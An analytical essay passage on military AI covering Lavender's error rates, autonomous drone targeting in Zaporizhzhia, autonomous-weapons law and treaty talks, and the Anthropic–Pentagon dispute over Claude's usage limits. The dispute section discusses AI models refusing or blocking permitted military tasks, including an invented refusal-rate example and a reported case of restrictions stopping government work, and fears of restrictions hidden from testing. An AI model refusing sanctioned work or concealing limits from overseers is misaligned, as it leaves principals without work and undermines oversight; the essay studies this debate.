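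The officers described three settings that people had chosen. The army accepted an error rate of about 10% when it approved Lavender, based on a manual check of a sample of several hundred names. The score at which a person counted as a militant changed over time, and lowering it produced more targets. Commanders also allowed a strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians if the target was a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders.

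The last setting expresses proportionality as a number. Under the law of war, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The law doesn't define "excessive" or give a ratio, but a limit of 15 does. The limit works much like the costs in a cost function, treating one junior militant's death as worth up to 15 bystanders' lives. As with the braking ratio, no test of the software could show that 15 was right.

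The error rate also changes what the limit means. Take 100 strikes on people Lavender marked, each of which kills the permitted 15 bystanders. If 10 of the 100 were not militants, the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,510 civilians, or 16.8 civilians per militant. In general the figure is

(N + e) / (1 − e),

where N is the number of bystanders killed per strike and e is the share of wrong names. If someone lowers the bar so that 30% of names are wrong, the figure rises to 21.9, although the official limit is still 15. An officer who adjusts the score may think of it as a technical matter, but it changes the moral ratio as surely as a new order would.

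The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that it judges proportionality for each strike.

The casualty limits are better supported than the other claims. In December 2024 the New York Times separately reported, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order from 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. The accounts of Lavender's accuracy and of how officers reviewed its output still rest mainly on Abraham's six sources.

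Armies used such numbers before AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary. The civilians living near a target have no part in choosing the number, but defenders can say that it restrains officers who would otherwise follow their own instincts, and that it leaves a record for a court. These are good reasons for a limit that sends difficult cases to someone senior, but they are much weaker if officers treat every strike below the limit as already approved, because the law requires a judgement about each attack.

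### What an approval is worth

One of the officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong, and 10 of those 100 belong to women. The army would formally have a human in the loop, unlike with weapons that attack without any approval, but checking the target's sex would catch only those 10 errors, and the officer would approve the other 90.

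More time would help only if reviewers used it to examine new evidence. The Minab target passed through intelligence staff, image specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the site's military status stayed high throughout. If five reviewers each had an even chance of noticing the mistake, and judged independently, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But reviewers who rely on the same false record and outdated images are not independent, and if the school doesn't appear in that material, the fifth reviewer is no more likely to find it than the first.

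An approval is a stronger check when the reviewer has separate information and can stop the strike without proving that the target is civilian. A civilian-harm team could have provided such a check at Minab, because its members start by asking who lives and works nearby. A new satellite picture or a search of public maps might also have been enough, and some targeting experts now want software to run these map searches automatically.

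After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. According to Zee News, they have already found some anomalies. The tools do what Central Command's staff wrongly expected the old version to do, and they may well find errors that tired people miss. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had warnings about old records in February and went ahead. A stricter design would remove a target from the list when its record expires, and keep it off until a named person has looked at a recent image and signed for it. This would slow some strikes on the first day of a war, mostly those on buildings.

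## Drones that choose their own targets, and the treaty talks

At Minab, people approved the target before anyone launched a missile. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It seems nobody had approved the exact point it was meant to hit. The drone crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

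### The petrol station and the propane tanks

Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others on the city, and Kramer (2026) reported their findings for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. By their account, human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. The drone carried a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. Its contents were unencrypted, so investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which types of object the software recognised and attacked, including propane tanks.

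The drone did not reach the propane tanks because, according to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. The immediate cause of the three deaths was thus a navigation error, but a more reliable drone would have avoided the building and hit a tank, which might have killed more people.

The evidence that the drone chose its own aim point is fairly good, though nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. A missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a programmed route without one. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the Times report, adds that a drone following a programmed route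 would not need an Nvidia chip. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the computer also compared the ground below with stored pictures to stay on course, and a drone might carry a computer for that alone.

The code listing object types is the strongest evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian description of it. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made them, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the Times article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

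### What a target profile leaves out

A target profile is the description that a weapon matches against its sensor data. One or more people decided to include propane tanks in this drone's profile and to send it to a petrol station in a city. Those two decisions contained the moral judgement. The law of war allows attacks only on military objectives, and a petrol station is normally a civilian object, although it can lose its protection if it supplies an army. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing autonomous drones on pumps and tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres. It isn't clear why Russia chose those targets.

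Ukraine has tested self-targeting drones too, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before the interview, said the drones had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians, Antena 3 reports. Whether an attack on a fuel tank is lawful depends on who uses the fuel and who is nearby, and a target profile that describes only the tank includes neither fact.

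Some profiles carry less of this risk. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, attacked radar emitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). An air-defence radar's signal reveals a lot about who owns it. A lorry's outline reveals less, and a person's outline reveals hardly anything about whether they can lawfully be attacked. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected, while a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection for as long as they take part. A person can therefore become or stop being a lawful target without looking any different to a camera.

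The search area matters as much as the profile. Suppose a weapon attacks every vehicle it takes for a military lorry. It recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian ones for military. Over a front-line road with 100 of each, it attacks about 95 military lorries and one civilian lorry. Over a town with 5 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, it attacks about 5 military and 10 civilian lorries. In general, the civilian share of the vehicles it attacks is

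fC / (fC + dM),

where C and M are the numbers of civilian and military lorries, f is the rate of mistakes and d the rate of correct recognition. The share is about 1% on the road and 68% in the town, with the same software and the same profile. An officer who draws the search area on a map therefore decides most of the risk to civilians, and so does one who lets the weapon go on searching after the army has moved out.

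### Would machines obey the law better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger, exhaustion or a wish for revenge. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. Arkin doesn't expect robots to be perfect, and has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can do better than people.

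When a car approaches a checkpoint without slowing down, a soldier who fears a bomb has a few seconds to decide, and may shoot a family that didn't see the sign. A robot could let the car come right up to it, because if there was a bomb, the army would lose a robot rather than a soldier. A remote-controlled robot has this advantage too, since its operator is somewhere safe. Soldiers' fear is therefore a good reason to move them out of danger, but it is a reason to let the machine decide only when no operator can stay in contact with it, or when the operator is too slow or too vengeful to be trusted with the decision.

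Many mistakes in war also have nothing to do with fear. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one from Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one direction. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the shots hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but opposes letting it make lethal decisions in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that a soldier judges intent while software only computes probabilities.

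Ramos treats this as a permanent limit, which is hard to establish for a technology improving so quickly. The story is better evidence than the theory. All the sources agreed and were wrong, so a machine with the same reports would probably have fired as well. Ramos does accept that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them.

Some experts go further than Arkin and say that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because an unguided bomb or shell cannot detect what it will hit. This is a good argument for software that can call off an attack. For example, a person could choose a fuel tank as the target, and the software could abort if it detected people nearby. A mistaken abort would lose the army a munition and perhaps an opportunity, which is usually a smaller loss than attacking a wrongly chosen target. The argument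 gives much less support to software that chooses what to attack. Ukrainian officials described a list of targets for the Zaporizhzhia drone but did not mention anything it should avoid.

The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that machines should follow stricter rules than people in the same situation. A soldier who kills a civilian in terror, or with no time to find out more, may have a partial excuse that a machine lacks. On that view, an autonomous weapon that made slightly fewer unlawful attacks than an average infantry unit would still not be good enough.

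### Who answers for a death

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow described what philosophers now call a responsibility gap, in which a machine's choice causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed for it. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers had warned that they couldn't predict everything it would do. Its commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have foreseen it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

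People chose the station at Zaporizhzhia and put propane tanks in the profile, so the strike doesn't fit that description. If the station was a civilian object, the order was unlawful before the drone took off, and whoever gave it is no less guilty because of the software or the wall. The public doesn't know who gave the order, and Russia is unlikely to put them on trial, but both would be equally true if a pilot had steered the drone.

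A responsibility gap is more likely when the order was lawful. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends after a formation of enemy tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the swarm searches for them one at a time. If a drone strike then violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

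One answer is that commanders are responsible for the error rate they accept, as they are when they waive alerts about old target records. But courts try people for particular acts, and would struggle to convict a commander over any one mistake if the army had tested the weapon carefully. So the gap is mostly in punishment. A government could narrow it by naming, before each mission, the officer who answers for the target profile and search area.

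Victims also need compensation, and Eggert points out that this doesn't require finding someone to blame. A state could owe compensation simply because its weapon caused the harm, or because the state benefited from using it. But Eggert sees a conflict between reducing harm and doing justice to victims. Suppose human-controlled weapons would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and courts could hold someone to account for 40 of those deaths. Autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 70, and courts could hold nobody to account. Insisting on human control would preserve the possibility of justice in 40 cases but result in 30 more wrongful deaths.

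Eggert doesn't settle how much weight accountability should have, but thinks preventing wrongs must come before making up for them, and that it would be perverse to prefer more deaths just so someone could answer for them. That seems right if the two death tolls are fixed. They may not be, because the prospect of a trial helps make officers careful. An army that no longer had to worry about trials might write looser target profiles and search larger areas, which could raise the number of deaths from 70 to 120.

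### The dignity objection

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who has campaigned against these weapons, argues that nobody should be killed unless a human has considered the case and judged the killing justified. In his view, a machine can match someone to a profile but can't understand what it means to end a life. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made a similar argument from human dignity, saying that it matters how people come to be killed as well as whether they are.

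Critics reply that being killed by a shell is not dignified either, since the gunner never sees the victims and often fires at a point on a map. Asaro's supporters can answer that somebody at least judged this place worth attacking at this time. But the Russian operators also picked a place, so it is hard to see how the objection could apply to this drone but not to a shell fired at the same petrol station. It applies much more clearly to a weapon that searches for people, because nobody has chosen its victims, even by their location.

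Bubynets ran when she saw the drone, according to Kramer. A pilot watching through its camera might have noticed her and turned away, while the software was apparently looking for tanks. But a pilot might not have spared her either, since the chance of mercy under human control depends on the person in control. In 2025, UN investigators concluded that Russian drone pilots in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on their screens.

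The dignity objection concerns who may decide to kill, so it would apply even to a machine that never made mistakes. But if autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, someone who rejected them on principle in every case would have to accept the additional deaths.

The ICRC's proposals avoid part of this problem. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. The ban might not cover a drone that looks for propane tanks, but one of the limits the ICRC has proposed since 2021 would allow such weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, which would exclude a tank at a petrol station.

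### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on autonomous weapons is set out in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. In *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Klare (2023) thought the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring these weapons into service. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

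The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgement depends on the situation. That is partly reasonable, since a crew under missile attack, such as a Patriot battery's, may have no time to approve each shot. But the standard doesn't require a human in the loop, so a commander who approves a target profile and a search area hours before the attack could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement.

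The Zaporizhzhia drone may not count as autonomous under the American definition. If the tanks at one petrol station are a "specific target group", an operator selected the group and the drone only picked one tank from it. The Pentagon's examples, such as a "particular formation of enemy tanks", suggest that a group has to be fairly narrow, but the Pentagon has not said how narrow.

Officials describe the policy in stronger terms than the directive uses. One told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But a weapon that fits the directive's definition of autonomous would attack with no human in the loop. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them,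 which would put the human on the loop rather than in it. It also says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon of that kind.

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. On 30 September it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

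According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would turn the phrase into law without making it clearer. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but told NOTUS that Congress could usefully require that a human decide whether to use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in US drone strikes. The group has also urged the Pentagon to limit waivers of the directive's reviews.

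Written policy also depends on the people who carry it out. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten can't represent all 300. Still, a commander can hardly exercise sound judgement about a weapon if nobody tracks how it behaves in the field.

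### Britain and the enemy's scruples

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop" (quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war*, 2026). That is probably true, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. But the law of war binds an army whatever its enemy does, and British drones would still need to be able to tell soldiers from civilians.

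Jamming is a better argument against requiring human approval. A drone that needs approval for its target becomes useless when an enemy cuts the radio link, and Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. This could justify an exception where the link has failed and few civilians remain, but not ending the requirement everywhere, including in towns and in conflicts without jamming.

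Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under Britain's plans, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. These records matter for Arkin's argument, because a ministry that doesn't count the civilians its forces kill now will have no way to show that autonomous weapons kill fewer.

### Geneva, November 2026

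Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Then Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's review conference, held in Geneva in November, should start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

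The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, which want more freedom to develop these weapons. Campaigners blamed Russia most.

Both governments have also argued over the years that the existing law of war is sufficient. This is a reasonable argument for Zaporizhzhia, because if the petrol station was a civilian object, the law already prohibited the attack, and Russia was very unlikely to obey a second prohibition. The argument is much weaker for the lorries in the town, where each attack might be an honest mistake and the fault lies in having sent that weapon there at all. Existing law requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but a new treaty could add the specific limits it lacks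 on how large an area a weapon may search, for how long, and for which kinds of object.

The states did agree on a two-year mandate. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews. The states had not committed to drafting a text before, but they have not agreed to be bound by it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

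The experts will face the same obstacle as the conference. The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so one party could block a limit on target profiles that the other 127 support. Every state has this veto, but it helps only those that prefer to have no rule, because armies remain free to build the weapons when talks fail. Ukraine, for example, can't use its veto to impose a limit on Russia.

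A defender of consensus could reasonably argue that no state should have to follow a standard it never accepted, and that a treaty without the main producers would achieve little. But consensus lets governments that might use these weapons block rules they don't accept, and the people most at risk often live in another country. The producers can also demand a weak text in return for their consent.

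States that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, as others did over landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear limit on target profiles within a few years, but it would probably not bind Russia, which sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia.

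## Anthropic, the Pentagon and who limits military AI

Without a treaty, limits on military AI come from an army's own government or from the companies that supply it. In early 2026 the two came into conflict in the United States, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for two purposes. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to national security, and two federal courts ruled opposite ways on whether it could do so.

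### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history, mostly from undisputed facts.

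Anthropic supplied the military with special models called Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting Claude select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

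In autumn 2025 officials wanted to put Claude on a new military platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too risky to use and that the military couldn't do without it.

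Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designations that day.

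### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of the two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

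Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for publicly criticising them, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling left the military free to switch to another supplier.

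On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Republican presidents nominated all three judges.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

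Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the same reading could cover a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay.

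| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose acts create the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | yes | no, Anthropic had refused a contract term |
| Was a hearing needed first? | yes | no, a later one was enough |
| Designation | struck down | upheld |

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On free speech, the courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Lin relied on the timing and on what officials had written, including Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential.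 It is hard to say what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly.

For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't extend that ban to the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and Lin's ruling blocked Hegseth's wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

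Lin asked whether officials had punished speech and whether they had followed the law. The D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth had enough support for finding a risk, and it deferred heavily to him on national security. Neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons are moral or whether Claude is good enough to choose targets. Neither ordered Anthropic to permit the two uses or the Pentagon to accept the limits.

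### Will the tool work?

Both sides made claims about reliability but worried about different failures. Anthropic said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei wrote in a January email to the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and wasn't second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations.

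Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it is well placed to know this, and it had a lot to lose by saying so. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Anthropic's willingness to lose contracts is decent evidence that it believed its warning, but it doesn't show that the warning was correct. Whether the warning holds could also change with each new model.

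The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse to work when soldiers needed it. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A commander who has planned an attack around an AI model can't stop halfway to dispute its refusal, and people on the commander's own side may die if it fails.

There is little evidence that this would happen with Claude. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás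 Maduro, on 3 January. But Anthropic took no known step to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

Anthropic can't switch Claude off in the middle of an operation either. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company can't see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The two disputed limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. According to Anthropic's brief, quoted in Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, the Pentagon eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had an "operational veto" over installed models. It argued instead that the company might hide new restrictions in a future version, and that tests might miss them.

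That is a more serious worry. The military will want newer models, and no test can cover every order that a model might receive in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. A supplier that agreed to every term could hide a restriction just as easily. The Pentagon can fairly answer that a company with declared moral objections has more reason to hide one. But a company planning to do that would have had little reason to spend months arguing for the limits in writing.

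In an invented example, the military lets a language model carry out attacks, and commanders give it 1,000 sound orders and 10 mistaken ones, such as an order to hit a school that an old record lists as a barracks. A cautious version of the model refuses 5% of the sound orders and 80% of the mistaken ones. It therefore blocks 50 sound attacks and 8 mistaken ones, or about six sound attacks for each mistaken one. A version that never refuses carries out all 10 mistaken attacks. As with the braking ratio, no test can show whether preventing one mistaken attack justifies blocking six sound ones, and somebody has to have the authority to decide that.

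### Who may set the limit

The Pentagon's claim to that authority rests on democratic accountability. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that those most accountable to Americans should set the terms of war. On this view, a company may decline the military's business, but may not become part of its systems and keep a veto over lawful operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary or cut the budget, but neither has such power over Amodei. An army with ten suppliers might also end up with ten sets of moral rules, and nobody could expect an officer under fire to remember which one applied.

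One episode from the negotiations supports the Pentagon's position. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in military decisions beyond its usage limits, and an offer to consider exceptions is more flexible than a flat ban. Even so, a commander seeking an exception would have had to wait for an executive's permission, which would have given the company a role in the decision.

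The weak point in the Pentagon's case is the word "lawful", because no American statute bans autonomous weapons as such. The main American rule is the Pentagon's own directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and can be rewritten by the Pentagon. A supplier that accepts all lawful uses is therefore letting its customer set some of the limits. Anthropic made a related argument that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address.

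Anthropic claimed less authority than Hegseth suggested. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A firm that won't sell its product for a use it thinks will kill the wrong people is making a decision about its own conduct. The department can still buy from other suppliers, and Hegseth himself had said there were many.

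This argument gets weaker as a supplier gets harder to replace. If one company's models were years ahead of the rest, its refusal could determine what the military was able to do, and the public would have a better claim to overrule it. Overruling the company would call for an open decision under a law such as the Defense Production Act, with no need to find that it might sabotage its product.

The Pentagon's right to choose its terms also doesn't settle how far it may go against a company that rejects them. It could have kept Anthropic out of its decisions just by buying from another company. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed a "clean break", because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. That is a reasonable argument for removing Claude from military work, but it can't justify the boycott Hegseth announced, which would also have covered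 a contractor's unrelated civilian business.

### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, terms that sound similar to what Anthropic had asked for. But the contract wording OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

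A limit tied to Pentagon policy weakens if the Pentagon drops its requirement for human control, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost its contracts, but the two companies did word their limits differently.

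OpenAI also said it would keep control over its technical safeguards, meaning the software and training that make its models refuse some requests. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, restrictions that any company trains into a model can count as manipulation. OpenAI's main protection from a designation is that the Pentagon is content with its terms.

In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and that July it signed a Pentagon agreement with the same $200 million ceiling. Not all of its staff agree with its managers, and employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

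### The people without a vote

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is accountable to the people a weapon may hit. The parents in Minab can't vote in American elections, and they have no say in Anthropic's terms of use. Anthropic's limits probably wouldn't have helped them either. Claude was reportedly part of the Maven targeting system on the day of that strike, but people approved the targets, so Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare didn't apply. Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance, protects only Americans.

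The Pentagon could reply that no army has ever answered to foreign civilians through elections. The law of war exists to protect them, and American forces must obey it whatever American voters want. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on the military investigating itself honestly and in public. More than six months after Minab, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Anthropic could reply that it doesn't claim to represent anyone abroad. If its models would pick the wrong targets, withholding them protects people nearby, whatever their nationality. But that protection lasts only as long as the company's policy does. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and a new chief executive or a bad financial year could end the remaining two. The people those restrictions protect would have no way to object and might never learn of the change.

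Congress could set a limit in law, which neither a defence secretary nor a chief executive could change alone. Americans would still be deciding about mostly foreign lives, but foreign governments and human rights groups could at least read the law and argue against it. The Senate's defence bill would do little of this because it only repeats the directive's undefined phrase.

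## Language models given life-and-death dilemmas

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued about which decisions a language model may take part in. Researchers have instead studied what models would decide, mostly by giving them the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas and comparing their answers with people's. Others have looked at medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care.

### Where a model's leanings come from

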